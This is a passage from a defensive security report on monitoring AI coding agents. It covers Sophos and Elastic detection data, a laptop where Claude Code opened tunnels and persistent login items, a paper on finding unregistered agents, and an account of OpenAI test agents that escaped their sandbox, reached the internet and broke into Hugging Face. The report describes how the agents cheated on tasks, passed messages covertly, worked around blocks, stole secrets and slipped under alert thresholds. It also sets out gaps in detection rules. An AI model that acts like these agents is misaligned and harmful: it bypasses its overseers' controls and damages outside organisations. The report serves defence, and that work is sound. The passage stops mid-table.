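The percentages show how the hits were distributed, not how often agents cause them. Sophos did not publish how many machines were in the study, how many ran agents or how many agent sessions there were. Without a count of harmless sessions, nobody can calculate a false-positive rate. The company has more than 625,000 customer organisations, according to its AI security report, but that is not the sample size.

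The blocking figures may come from a small sample. The smallest total that produces the three published shares for blocking hits is 73, with 41 hits for credential access, 21 for execution and 3 for "Disrupt". The shares of the four credential rules (42.6, 36.2, 12.8 and 8.5 per cent) fit a total of 47. Larger totals are possible, but percentages from a large sample would seldom fit totals this small. If 41 machines had credential blocks, that would be 8 per cent of 500 machines running agents but 0.08 per cent of 50,000.

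Sophos also doesn't say how many hits were harmless and how many were harmful. Its report *Fake AI, real malware* offers a little indirect evidence. The company reviewed a year of investigations that its managed detection service had tagged as "AI activity" and confirmed 34 cases. Nearly all involved attackers distributing malware through fake versions of AI products. This suggests that misbehaving coding agents seldom led to confirmed incidents among these customers, though the review would miss untagged cases.

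The June data comes from one vendor's Windows customers, and other products with different rules would produce different shares. Sophos calls its analysis a first pass and says the shift in what counts as normal activity is not yet large, but the trend is clear. It published no data from earlier weeks, so the trend cannot be confirmed from the data.

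## One ambiguous developer laptop: Elastic, July 2026

The Sophos percentages combine many machines, but an analyst has to judge each machine separately. Elastic, which sells a SIEM and an EDR product called Elastic Defend, reconstructed four days of activity on one Mac whose user worked with Claude Code. On the fourth day, shells running under the agent sent a password to a public tunnel address, opened a local service to the internet and installed a program to keep it open. Elastic did not conclude whether this was an intrusion or a developer's makeshift way of reaching a dashboard remotely.

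### Four days of alerts

Two searches led Elastic's researchers to the laptop on 23 July. One started from a domain with a poor reputation on VirusTotal, a service that collects antivirus verdicts, and the other from a group of related endpoint alerts. The laptop's earlier records contained alerts from 20 July onwards.

On 20 July, Elastic Defend classified VPN software as malicious, first pritunl-client and later wireguard-go. Elastic concedes that such verdicts on commercial VPN programs can be noise. Some SIEM rules also fired for discovery, in which a program lists what is on a machine or network.

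The next day, a shell ran a Python script called `mcp_clean_landers.py`, which connected to an analytics site and set off a rule for suspicious scripts. Its requests appear to have fetched data rather than sent any. On the same day, the text utility `cat` wrote to `MEMORY.md`, a file where Claude Code keeps notes between sessions. An attacker could plant instructions there, but Elastic interprets the write as the agent updating its own notes through a shell. On 22 July, the number of processes started by AI tools rose sharply, which is often harmless.

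The session of 23 July relied on reverse tunnels. A laptop behind a router or firewall normally can't accept connections from the internet. With a reverse tunnel, a program on the laptop opens an outgoing connection to a provider, the provider publishes a web address, and anyone who visits that address reaches the laptop through the open connection. localhost.run, Cloudflare Quick Tunnels and ngrok provide these tunnels, which developers use to share unfinished work and intruders use to get past firewalls.

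Claude Code was running with options such as `--allow-dangerously-skip-permissions`, so its actions needed fewer approvals. A shell under the agent repeatedly requested the login page at a localhost.run address until it responded. The shell then submitted a user name and password, fetched a summary and extracted a figure labelled `spend`. A similar command logged in at a Cloudflare address and extracted `spend` and `ads`. The endpoint sensor recorded the command line, where the password was readable. Elastic describes the password as sent in plaintext, but the commands it reproduces use `https` addresses, so the connection would have been encrypted.

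The session also started `cloudflared`, Cloudflare's tunnel program, to publish a service running on the laptop. Elastic did not capture the program's arguments and shows a typical command instead, so the tunnel's link to the dashboard is likely but inferred. A copy of ngrok appeared in the project's folder the same day.

Finally, the session installed several LaunchAgents, with names including `server`, `tunnel` and `watchdog`. LaunchAgents are configuration files that make macOS start a program when the user logs in, as the Windows startup folder did in the Sophos case. The session set the watchdog to run every 60 seconds and checked that the public login page still responded.

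### Six detections, none for the whole sequence

| Activity on 23 July | Detection |
|---|---|
| login at a localhost.run address | Unusual Network Connection to Suspicious Top Level Domain |
| `cloudflared` contacts Cloudflare | Unusual Network Connection to Suspicious Web Service |
| ngrok in the project folder | malicious file |
| LaunchAgents written and loaded | Persistence via GenAI Tool |
| search for related running programs | Process Discovery via Built-In Applications |
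| shells and other programs started by the agent | GenAI or MCP Server Child Process Execution |

Elastic acknowledges that no single rule covered the whole sequence. The first alert showed only a connection to an address ending in `.life`, and the fourth showed only a new login item.

The LaunchAgents also make it harder to trace the tunnel and watchdog to the agent. Once macOS has loaded a LaunchAgent, the system program `launchd` starts the tunnel or watchdog, so Claude Code no longer appears as an ancestor in the process tree. A rule that looks for an AI tool higher in the tree would miss every run of a watchdog that runs every minute. In Elastic's records, ngrok first appeared under a shell and later under `launchd`. A rule therefore had the best chance of connecting the lasting tunnel with the agent during installation.

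### A remote dashboard or an intrusion

On the innocent reading, the developer ran an advertising dashboard on the laptop and wanted to use it from elsewhere. The figures for `spend` and `ads` fit this, and so does the name of the earlier Python script, since "landers" is advertising jargon for landing pages. The LaunchAgents shared a naming pattern, apparently the dashboard's. The process search was for related programs, and Elastic thinks it may have been meant to check that the services were still running rather than to find security tools.

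On the other reading, an intruder was using the agent, directly or through a prompt injection, to build a way back into the laptop. The tunnel avoids the firewall, and the LaunchAgents survive a restart. Repeated requests to one address resemble malware contacting its controller. An intruder could have named the files after a real project to make them look familiar.

Some of the apparently incriminating evidence is weak. The script contained the Cyrillic word for "check", but a Russian-speaking developer could have written it or asked the agent to. All localhost.run customers share the domain that VirusTotal flagged, so one customer's abuse affects the reputation of everyone's tunnels. Elastic emphasises the order of events from 20 July, but the researchers pieced it together after finding the 23 July session. Three days of activity on any busy developer's laptop might include a few odd alerts,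 and Elastic doesn't compare this laptop with other machines.

The details somewhat favour the innocent explanation. An intruder who could already run commands on the laptop could have queried the dashboard locally, so they had little need to log in through a public address, but they might have been testing a route to use later.

Even if the developer set everything up in good faith, anyone who found the address could reach the login page of an application on a company laptop. Elastic therefore advises treating this combination as high severity but not as confirmed malware, and the SOC can close the tunnel before it knows who wanted it open.

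### What would have settled it

Elastic's account is based on process, file and network records. It contains no prompt, no record of the developer's assignment and no statement from the developer.

The prompt would probably have been the most useful. A request such as "make my dashboard reachable from my phone and restart the tunnel if it drops" would explain nearly everything in the table. If the developer had asked only for a change to a chart, the investigator would need to find out what led the agent to set up a tunnel, perhaps a web page or file it had read. Claude Code can export the prompt, and Elastic Security Labs' *Monitoring Claude Code/Cowork at scale with OTel in Elastic* (2026) describes how Elastic's own security team collects logs from Claude Code and Cowork, but the laptop case includes no such record.

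A prompt alone would not rule out an intruder or a dishonest employee, since either could have typed it. The developer's assignment would show whether there was a reason to run the dashboard and whether the company had agreed to publish it. An investigator could phone the developer to ask who started the session and whether the LaunchAgents were familiar, though a dishonest developer could lie. If the dashboard kept an access log, the investigator could check the developer's answer against its record of who had logged in through the tunnel.

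Elastic also reviewed three shorter cases on other machines:

- Under Claude Code, Apple-signed copies of Python and the scripting tool `osascript` wrote JavaScript to a temporary folder and ran it repeatedly.
- A Cursor agent tried to extract decrypted entries from Keychain, the macOS password store, looking for access tokens for the project-management service Linear and for MCP servers, and endpoint controls blocked it.
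- Claude Code, running with permission checks bypassed, downloaded an unsigned program, tried to remove the marker that makes macOS check downloaded files, tried to re-sign the program, and probed a shell startup file.

### Building blocks and outcomes

Elastic handles this ambiguity by separating two kinds of rule. A building-block rule creates a low-severity alert that supplies context for other alerts and normally stays out of the analysts' queue. One such rule, GenAI or MCP Server Child Process Execution, records the programs an AI tool starts, including routine ones such as `git status`. The increase on 22 July would not have justified a phone call, but an analyst investigating the LaunchAgents the next day could use those alerts to see when the agent became busy and what it started.

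An outcome rule fires when a process does something that matters in itself, such as accessing stored credentials, opening a reverse tunnel or installing a program that will survive a restart, even if the parent program is trusted. A 31 July post in Elastic Security Labs' *Detection Engineering* (2026) recommends such rules over trusting everything an agent starts. It advises customers to adjust noisy rules by process ancestry but to keep alerts on credentials and outgoing connections active.

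Elastic has since extended this approach to cloud services. detection.fyi, a catalogue of detection rules, lists an October 2026 rule that fires when a coding agent, directly or through its shell, runs a command that destroys cloud infrastructure or accounts. The developer may have asked the agent to delete a storage bucket, but a mistaken deletion would do enough damage to justify checking with them.

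### What an exemption removes

The quickest way to reduce alerts from coding agents is to exempt every process that runs under a signed, approved agent. But the signature only proves who published the agent, not who is instructing it or whether the programs it starts are safe.

Suppose a company has one rule for each activity below, and Claude Code triggers these rules 313 times on one laptop in a day. The numbers are invented.

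| Activity under Claude Code | No exemption | Whole process tree exempt | Narrow exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| runs `git status` | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| reads Claude Code's own token from Keychain | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| reads the browser's saved passwords | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| opens a reverse tunnel | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| installs a LaunchAgent | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Alerts** | **313** | **0** | **3** |

At ten minutes each, 313 alerts would take an analyst about 52 hours to review. The broad exemption eliminates that work but also hides the three events worth investigating. The narrow exemptions keep those three, which would take half an hour to review.

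The token in the second row is a real complication. According to Elastic, Claude Code's documented behaviour includes a Keychain command that prints the agent's own access token, which looks like credential theft. A narrow exemption for it could read:

```
skip the alert only if all of these are true:
    the process descends from a signed copy of Claude Code
    the program is the macOS "security" tool
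    the item requested is exactly "Claude Code-credentials"
```

A request for any other Keychain item would still raise an alert. But even a careful exemption removes some protection, because a hijacked agent could also run the exempted command and then send the token to an attacker. The company would need another rule to detect the upload.

### Elastic's own exemptions

Elastic's published rules include narrow exemptions of this kind. One rule, *Execution via OpenClaw Agent*, covers OpenClaw, a personal AI agent that can run shell commands. The rule fires when OpenClaw starts a shell, a script interpreter or one of several other programs, such as `curl`. It exempts five exact commands, all of which list devices on the local network. According to the documentation, legitimate build scripts and downloads can still trigger it.

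Exempting two network-listing commands, each in two spellings, addressed 99 per cent of the rule's noise, according to a March 2026 change note in a mirrored copy of the rule's source file, Elastic's *Execution via OpenClaw Agent* (2026). The note does not define noise or give the number of alerts. If the rule had previously raised 1,000 alerts, one of them harmful, and the exemption had left about 10, including the harmful one, precision would have risen from 0.1 to about 10 per cent.

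The same change reduced noise less on three other rules for AI tools: 74 per cent for access to sensitive files, 34 per cent for connections to unusual domains and 19 per cent for changes to the tools' configuration. A few repeated patterns evidently caused much of the noise in some rules but not in others.

The sensitive-file rule, Elastic's *GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files* (2025), has high severity and covers browser password databases, cloud credentials and shell startup files. It exempts only files named `Local State` in certain Windows application folders. Chrome normally keeps its `Local State` file in a different folder, so an agent that opened it would still raise an alert.

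A larger gap in this rule is that it checks the name of the program that opens the file, not the programs above it in the process tree. On a Mac, the rule fires if Claude Code opens a cloud credential file itself, but not if Claude Code runs `cat ~/.aws/credentials`, as in the earlier example of Mira's session, because `cat` is then the program that opens the file. On Linux, the sensor does not yet report when a program opens an existing file, so the rule cannot detect any reads.

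Other rules cover part of the gap. Elastic has an endpoint rule called Credential Access via GenAI Tool Descendant. Another rule, listed on detection.fyi, matches any process under Cursor or Visual Studio Code that opens at least two different sensitive files, so it would miss the theft of a single key.

### Agents started without permission checks

Elastic's rule *GenAI CLI Started with Unsafe Permission Bypass* looks for sessions started with command-line options that turn off approvals or grant them automatically in Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot and OpenCode. The rule has medium severity and a risk score of 47. An alert means that a person is less likely to stop a bad command, but the agent may not have run one. Elastic advises the analyst to check what the agent started afterwards.

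Elastic lists three sources of false positives: approved test environments without outgoing network access, internal scripts that start agents with approvals off, and developers who habitually turn approvals off. Each start with approvals off produces an alert, so a developer who starts Claude Code this way 20 times a day produces 20 alerts. Elastic suggests limiting exceptions to particular machines or groups of users. An exception for an isolated build server, for example, would leave the rule active on developers' laptops.

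The rule checks only the command line, so it would probably miss a developer who turns approvals off in a configuration file or during a session. Claude Code's log of permission changes could catch some of these cases. One of the options the rule looks for appeared on the laptop on 23 July, but Elastic does not list the rule among those that fired. The rule may not yet have been in use.

### Endpoint alerts that descend from an AI tool

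Another rule, Elastic Defend Alerts from GenAI Utility or Descendant, combines separate endpoint alerts into one finding. The version dated 25 November 2026 has critical severity and a risk score of 99 (Elastic, 2026). The rule collects alerts from processes that have an AI tool among their recorded ancestors, and it fires when at least two different detections share the same AI tool as an ancestor. Twenty repeats of one detection would not trigger it. The SIEM runs the rule every five minutes on roughly the last nine minutes of data, so it can miss two detections that are half an hour apart.

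An earlier version, from March, had no two-detection minimum. Elastic excluded four detections from that version and nine from the November one. The documentation still warns that builds, package installations and approved scripts can raise alerts, and that companies may need to exempt approved automation. The two-detection minimum should remove many isolated false alerts, but a real attack that sets off only one detection no longer meets it.

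The July laptop illustrates this drawback. Elastic's account names two endpoint detections for 23 July, Persistence via GenAI Tool and the malicious-file verdict on ngrok. The November rule excludes the persistence detection, probably because that detection already names the AI tool and raises its own alert. The rule also ignores the two network alerts, because they came from the SIEM and it counts only endpoint alerts. Only the ngrok detection is left, and the rule needs at least two, so on these detections alone it would not have fired. The March version would have fired on ngrok if the shell that started it had descended from Claude Code.

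## Finding agents that nobody registered: a controlled test on endpoints

Elastic's rules for AI tools apply only when the sensor recognises the tool, usually by its program name. But an employee can write an agent in a few dozen lines of Python, and the sensor then records only `python.exe`. Such an agent doesn't send logs to the SIEM or have its own account, so the monitoring described so far would mostly miss it.

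### How many companies keep an inventory

*Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), from the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance, reports on a survey of 285 IT and security professionals conducted in September and October 2025. Only 21 per cent, or about 60 people, said their organisations had a "real-time registry or inventory of their agents". Another 32 per cent relied on records that were not real-time, 32 per cent planned to build a registry within a year, and 8 per cent had none.

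Just over half of the respondents had some kind of record, though not necessarily a real-time or reliable one. The most common places for a registry were a custom or standalone database (60 per cent) and the company's identity provider (42 per cent), according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026). An identity provider would miss a script that runs under an employee's login.

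A second survey, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), found that 82 per cent of organisations had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, and 68 per cent reported high confidence in their visibility. At least half must therefore have reported both. The two answers can be consistent, because a team that searches hard will find more agents and may have good reason to be confident, though the Alliance treats them as a contradiction. The unknown agents were most often found in internal automation or scripting environments (51 per cent), where home-made agents are likely to run.

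Respondents to this survey reported agents they had already found, although the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) claimed in the headline of its press release that 82 per cent of enterprises have unknown agents. The survey received 418 responses in January 2026. Strata Identity paid for the first survey and helped write its questions, and Token Security, which sells agent discovery, did the same for the second.

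### What agents leave on a computer

In *Detecting Shadow AI*, a paper from November 2026, Jeremy Canale and Fabien Soulis tested whether a company can find unregistered agents on its Windows computers. They distinguish nine classes of agent and related software, and six layers of evidence: name and signer, running processes, network connections, installation records, configuration and traces of past use. The table shows the layers where each class is most visible.

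| Class | Examples | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Command-line coding agents | Claude Code, Codex CLI | all except installation |
| Desktop agents | Claude Desktop | all except processes |
| AI code editors | Cursor, Windsurf | all except processes |
| Agents inside other code editors | GitHub Copilot, Cline | connections, installation, configuration |
| Programs that run models locally | Ollama, LM Studio | all six |
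| AI browsers and browser extensions | Perplexity Comet | name, installation, past use |
| Programming kits for agents | CrewAI, OpenAI Agents SDK | connections, installation |
| Home-made agents | a script that calls a model in a loop and runs commands | processes, connections |
| Supporting software | MCP servers, relays to a model | processes, configuration |

The classes overlap, because Claude Code can run inside a code editor and start MCP servers. On Canale's laptop, Claude Code left evidence in all six layers. A home-made Python agent on the same laptop left only a shell and a connection to a model service.

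### Names and behaviour

Canale and Soulis divide the evidence into identity and behaviour. Identity features are strings that name a piece of software or a service, such as a product's file name, its signer, a package or the host it connects to. Behavioural features are everything else a sensor can observe, including the shape of the process tree and the number, timing and volume of connections. Generic names such as `python.exe` and `cmd.exe` count as behaviour because they describe what a process does without identifying a product.

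A behavioural rule is attractive because it might find agents that are on nobody's list. The one they tested looks like this:

```
flag a process if all of these are true:
    it is an interpreter or runtime, such as Python or Node.js
    it holds an outbound connection on port 443
    it has a shell among its descendants
```

Port 443 is the usual port for encrypted web traffic. Together, the conditions describe a script that talks to a remote service and runs commands, which is roughly what a home-made agent does, but ordinary software does this too. The table shows how the rule applies to three programs from the test. PyPI and the npm registry are public collections of software packages, and `npm install` is the command JavaScript developers use to fetch a package.

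| | Home-made agent | Its twin | `npm install` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreter or runtime | Python | Python, same script | Node.js |
| Connects on port 443 to | Anthropic's API | PyPI | npm registry |
| Shell | `cmd.exe`, kept open | `cmd.exe`, kept open | `cmd.exe`, for the package's install script |
| Rule's verdict | flagged | flagged | flagged |

Canale and Soulis call the first two programs behavioural twins because they differ only in the name of the remote service. A detector that uses only behaviour must give the same result for any two programs that behave identically. If one is an agent and the other is not, the detector must either miss the agent or falsely flag the other program.

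The logic is trivial, as they acknowledge, and it strictly applies only to exact twins, while `npm install` only resembles an agent. A model streams its reply in small pieces, and an agent tends to run its next command just after the reply ends, so a detector that measured timing and volume might tell an agent from a package manager. They leave that for future work, so their results count against one simple kind of behavioural rule but not against better ones.

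### Naming the remote service

Their own program, the open-source Agent Detector, uses both behaviour and identity to detect agents. It scans a computer once an hour, using a catalogue of 39 tools and 184 entries for AI services. Its central rule reports a probable agent when a process is connected to a model and has a shell or interpreter as a child or grandchild process.

The difficult part is establishing that the remote service is a model. Windows lists the IP address of each connection but not the host name, and many model providers use content-delivery networks, whose addresses also serve unrelated websites. Agent Detector therefore looks in the DNS cache, where Windows briefly keeps the names it has looked up and their addresses. It also checks connections against the address ranges that Anthropic reserves for its API. A match gives medium confidence, the minimum that counts as a detection.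 A connection to a shared network gives only low confidence unless the process also runs a shell.

Commercial discovery tools depend more heavily on product names. Microsoft says Defender discovers more than 20 supported local agents on Windows and macOS. Its inventory has one entry for each combination of user, device and agent type, so Claude Code running in 15 project folders for one user on one device would count once. This kind of discovery would not list a home-made script, because the script is not a supported product.

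### Twelve agents on one laptop

Canale and Soulis ran the test on Canale's development laptop under Windows 11 Home. The test set contained 12 synthetic agents, 9 harmless workloads and 3 AI components (for example, a program that queries a model but has no tools). They ran the set five times with an ordinary user's rights and five times with an administrator's. In each trial they started a program, waited 8 seconds and observed it for 24 seconds. Agent Detector scanned three times in that period, while the simpler detectors sampled about once a second.

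The synthetic agents imitated the agent activity that an endpoint sensor would observe. Most called a real model service every five seconds with an invalid key and sent a harmless command to a shell that stayed open. The service rejected each call, so no model chose an action. The harmless workloads included three behavioural twins, five developer tasks and a script that had inherited a setting containing a model service's address.

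A detector gets credit in the table if it flagged the program in most of the five runs with ordinary rights.

| Detector | Agents flagged, of 12 | Harmless workloads flagged, of 9 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program names only | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| Behavioural rule | 9 | 4 | 69% |
| Same rule for any program | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 100% |

Matching program names could not catch the synthetic agents, because none of them was a real product, but it did find the real AI tools on the laptop. Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and `npm install`. Both missed an agent that used a local model and one that drove a browser instead of a shell. The narrower rule also missed an agent whose copy of Node.js was named `updater.exe`. Outside the staged trials, the broader rule flagged Claude Code, but also VS Code (a code editor) and Explorer (the program that runs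 the Windows desktop).

Agent Detector's 12 detections relied on different evidence. Six agents connected to Anthropic's reserved addresses, which alone was enough to detect them. Four used providers on shared networks, and the detector caught them only because they also ran a shell, so these detections required both identity and behaviour. Of the other two, one used a local model and one had a setting that pointed to an unknown relay, a server that passes requests on to a model. The test favoured the detector by giving half the agents a provider with reserved addresses.

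Agent Detector also flagged all three AI components, including the program that had no tools, so a finding does not always mean an agent. If a detection required evidence of both a model and a shell, Agent Detector would detect 10 agents instead of 12.

### Why the perfect score is too good

An earlier version of Agent Detector flagged the script with the inherited setting. The next version missed all four agents on shared networks. Canale and Soulis corrected both faults and reran the same trials, but they acknowledge that these five cases are no longer a fair test. Two of the 12 agents were detected in only three of five runs. With administrator rights, the total was 11.

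Nine harmless workloads are too few to give a reliable false-alarm rate. They were not a random sample of developers' work, and even if they had been, zero flags out of nine would be compatible with a true false-positive rate as high as about a third. The precision figures also depend on a test set in which more than half of the programs were agents, a far higher share than is likely on company laptops. Canale and Soulis say the test is too small to rank the detectors and only shows where each kind of evidence fails.

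A proposed field study would run the detector silently on real employees' computers for a few weeks. Until someone does this study, nobody will know how often the detector would raise false alarms in a company.

### What an hourly scan misses

In the main test, each scan came seconds after the agent started, which is the best case. Canale and Soulis ran two further experiments to find out what happens later.

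The first test used an agent that called Anthropic's API every ten seconds and closed the connection five seconds after each call. Agent Detector scanned it 40 times at random intervals. The agent had a connection open during 18 of the scans, and Agent Detector reported it in 15, or 38 per cent of all 40 scans. Only 4 scans found the connection and a shell at the same time.

If such an agent works all day and the scans are independent, eight hourly scans have about a 98 per cent chance of finding it at least once. If it works for five minutes a day, the chance is about 3 per cent. A script that runs once for five seconds has at most a 1 in 720 chance of coinciding with a scan.

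The second experiment covered the four providers on shared networks. An agent that keeps its connection open does not need to look up the provider's name again, so the entry in the DNS cache expires while the agent is still working. The detector could not identify any connection after 295 seconds. For OpenAI, whose entries last at most 60 seconds, it could identify the connection for 55 seconds in one repetition, ten seconds in another and not at all in the third. An hourly scan would usually miss such an agent, even though all four providers counted as detected in the main test.

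Scanning more often would help, but even with a scan every minute, a script that runs for five seconds would have only about a 1 in 12 chance of overlapping with one. Each scan takes about 0.15 seconds and uses about 0.4 seconds of processor time across several cores, so scanning every minute would use roughly ten minutes of processor time a day.

An EDR sensor that records events continuously could avoid most of these timing problems. If it recorded name lookups, it would still have the name after the cache had dropped it, and it could catch the short script. Canale and Soulis suggest a rule that fires when a process looks up a model service and then starts a shell. They did not test this rule, so their results are better evidence about periodic scanning than about EDR.

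### Agents that remain out of sight

Even a continuous sensor on the Windows side would miss some agents. Every detector in the test missed an agent in WSL 2, which runs Linux in a virtual machine inside Windows, because the agent's processes and connections do not appear in Windows' tables. Other virtual machines and containers can hide an agent in the same way, and the sensor cannot detect agents in a provider's cloud. Canale and Soulis leave these cases to controls on the network, in the cloud or in the software that manages virtual machines.

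One test agent reached its model through an undeclared relay, a server that was not in the catalogue and whose address appeared only in the script. Agent Detector missed the agent because nothing identified the server as a model service. Both behavioural rules flagged it, so matching on behaviour can find an agent that matching on identity misses, but it also flags `npm install`. A company could use the behavioural rule as a building-block rule, like Elastic's, to keep routine matches out of the analysts' queue.

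Agents that edit files or call web services from within their own process may never start a shell. If their provider uses a shared network, Agent Detector can report them only with low confidence. A user who wants to hide an agent can exploit any of these gaps or, with administrator rights, switch the detector off. Agent Detector writes a summary of each scan to the Windows event log, so the SIEM can at least raise an alert when a computer's summaries stop arriving.

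### Keeping the inventory current

A catalogue of names also goes out of date. An earlier catalogue lacked some of Anthropic's reserved addresses. Checking a laptop against it also turned up apparent leftovers of GitHub's command-line agent, which was not installed there, because GitHub's extension for VS Code had begun to use the same folder. Canale and Soulis compare the upkeep to maintaining antivirus signatures.

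The agents themselves add to the work, since they create scripts, scheduled jobs and MCP servers that nobody has registered, and some of these call models in turn. The paper describes the growth with a simple model:

```
next month's stock = stock × (1 − r + c) + n

r = share of the unregistered tools retired each month
c = new tools that each existing tool creates per month, on average
n = new tools that employees' agents create per month
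```

If c is larger than r, the stock grows exponentially. In the paper's illustration, n is 0.5 tools per employee and c is 0.10. Retiring 5 per cent of the tools a month is then too slow to stop exponential growth, while retiring 15 per cent holds the stock at 0.5 / (0.15 − 0.10) = 10 tools per employee. These numbers are invented, and Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of how fast such tools create others. The model also omits limits on growth, such as computing budgets and the supply of useful tasks. The dependence on r is less speculative, because a company can retire only the tools it has found, apart from those that fall out of use by themselves.

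## Alerts before and during the Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Monitoring tools at both companies produced signals before or during the break-in. OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's publications describe both the signals and how people responded, whereas the Sophos and Elastic data seldom recorded what happened after an alert fired.

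The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software vulnerabilities. Each ran in an isolated sandbox that was supposed to have no direct internet access, and fetched software packages from an internal server running Artifactory. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from doing risky security work, to measure their full ability.

Some of the tasks may have been impossible, since no model had ever solved 198 of the 898. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They found flaws in the package server and used it to leave each other messages and to reach the internet. Most of the activity came from an internal research model trained to be persistent, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

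### Signals at OpenAI from May to July

An internal team noticed the first signal around 26 May, when it saw an agent using the improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI does not say what the team concluded or whom it told. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the board.

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights on the package server and created two administrator accounts. OpenAI reports no alert for this step. The next day, a monitoring tool detected a port sweep, in which a program tries many network addresses to find services that accept connections. Responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

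OpenAI does not give their reason. A hacking test is likely to produce port sweeps, so they may have treated the alert as a benign true positive. The test would explain the sweep, but it did not require agents to communicate through the package server. The agents kept their administrator rights for another eight days.

Late on 4 July, heavy activity by the agents made the server stop working, which led to another alert on 5 July. Responders found an account, plug-ins and settings that nobody had authorised, and concluded that someone or something had gained administrator-level control. They took the server offline the same day and revoked the agents' credentials. The rebuilt server blocked the known flaws and no longer relied on a password shared by many agents. OpenAI reported the vulnerability to the software's maker, JFrog, on 6 July and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

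This response repaired the server within a day or so, but the agents still had the same reasons to break out of it. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt server came online. They later exploited more flaws to widen that access.

OpenAI reports no alert of its own between 8 and 18 July, although the agents were very active for most of that time. Staff of the research organisations METR and Redwood Research counted roughly 1,200 agents on a new message board (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet, but the agent then found another route.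 An alert on the blocked attempt could have given responders about a day's warning.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and attributed it to an autonomous agent system whose model it could not identify. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI detected unusual calls from the package server's roles to the service that manages accounts and permissions. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors, and took control of an underlying server. OpenAI does not report any use of the sensor credentials, but an intruder with such credentials might be able to interfere with monitoring.

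The agents that triggered this alert were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, which OpenAI considers separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face break-in. That break-in had ended almost six days before the alert. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored with an outside provider. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI realised the two companies were investigating the same incident.

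### What Hugging Face detected, and when

Hugging Face's technical timeline of 27 July, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. Hugging Face recovered these actions from the agent's logs on an outside code sandbox that the agent had used as a base, so the figure is not a count of events in the company's own SIEM.

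noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) gives the number of actions per day:

| Date | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | escape from OpenAI's sandbox, setting up a way to send commands |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | reconnaissance |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | spread through Hugging Face's servers |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | internal network and source code |
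| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | copying data out, keeping access, cleaning up |

About 28 per cent of the actions took place on the first two days, mostly outside Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI, an agent first made a Hugging Face server reveal confidential data at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. The last recorded action came nearly 58 hours later. This agrees with the "roughly two and a half days" inside its infrastructure that Hugging Face reports in a passage quoted by skybrian, in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

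The defenders had much less time than that to prevent serious damage. According to Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026), which also draws on the timeline, the agent went from its first foothold to full control of a server in 4 hours and 53 minutes. By 22:43 on the Saturday, according to noze, it had used a stolen credential to gain administrator rights across several groups of servers.

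The time of the first alert is unsettled. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says only that the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week". That suggests Monday, or Sunday if the week starts then. In noze's account, the security team had cut network access before the last action, so a person had responded by 14:14 on Monday. If no alert fired before the first disclosure of data, the delay between the first alert and the network cut was between a few minutes and 58 hours.

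According to noze, several layers of Hugging Face's security tools produced signals, including the SIEM and software that analyses running programs. But Hugging Face did not raise the alerts to the right severity, and the signals were not connected to each other while the attack was running.

This seems to conflict with Hugging Face's earlier statement that it detected the compromise by correlating signals. The company credits language-model triage, in which a model reads security records to separate real signals from noise. Both accounts could be true if the correlation came late, after the agent had gained administrator rights. noze's wording is probably too strong, since staff cut off access while the agent was still active.

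Hugging Face does not report how many alerts the model read, how many harmless ones it escalated, or whether an ordinary correlation rule would have flagged the same servers sooner. Its account is evidence that language-model triage helped once, but it cannot be used to estimate a detection rate.

Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), writes for SANS that correlation was difficult partly because the agent's reconnaissance appeared as low-confidence probes that each fell below the threshold for escalation. With the earlier threshold of 40 points, eight probes worth 5 points each would open a case if they came from one account, but the tool might record eight unrelated scores of 5 if they came from eight temporary sandboxes using different credentials. Hugging Face describes the attack as coming from a swarm of short-lived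 sandboxes, so there may have been no stable account or address to group the alerts by.

The agent also sent its commands through well-known public web services, including Hugging Face's own datasets, so a rule based on domain reputation would not have fired. The traffic was in the logs, but it was encoded. According to noze, a simple search found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators recovered after decoding it.

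### Three kinds of detection failure

A monitoring system can fail because no tool produces a signal, because nobody connects the signals, or because people understand a signal and decide not to act. The table assigns one outcome to each event.

| Date | Event | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
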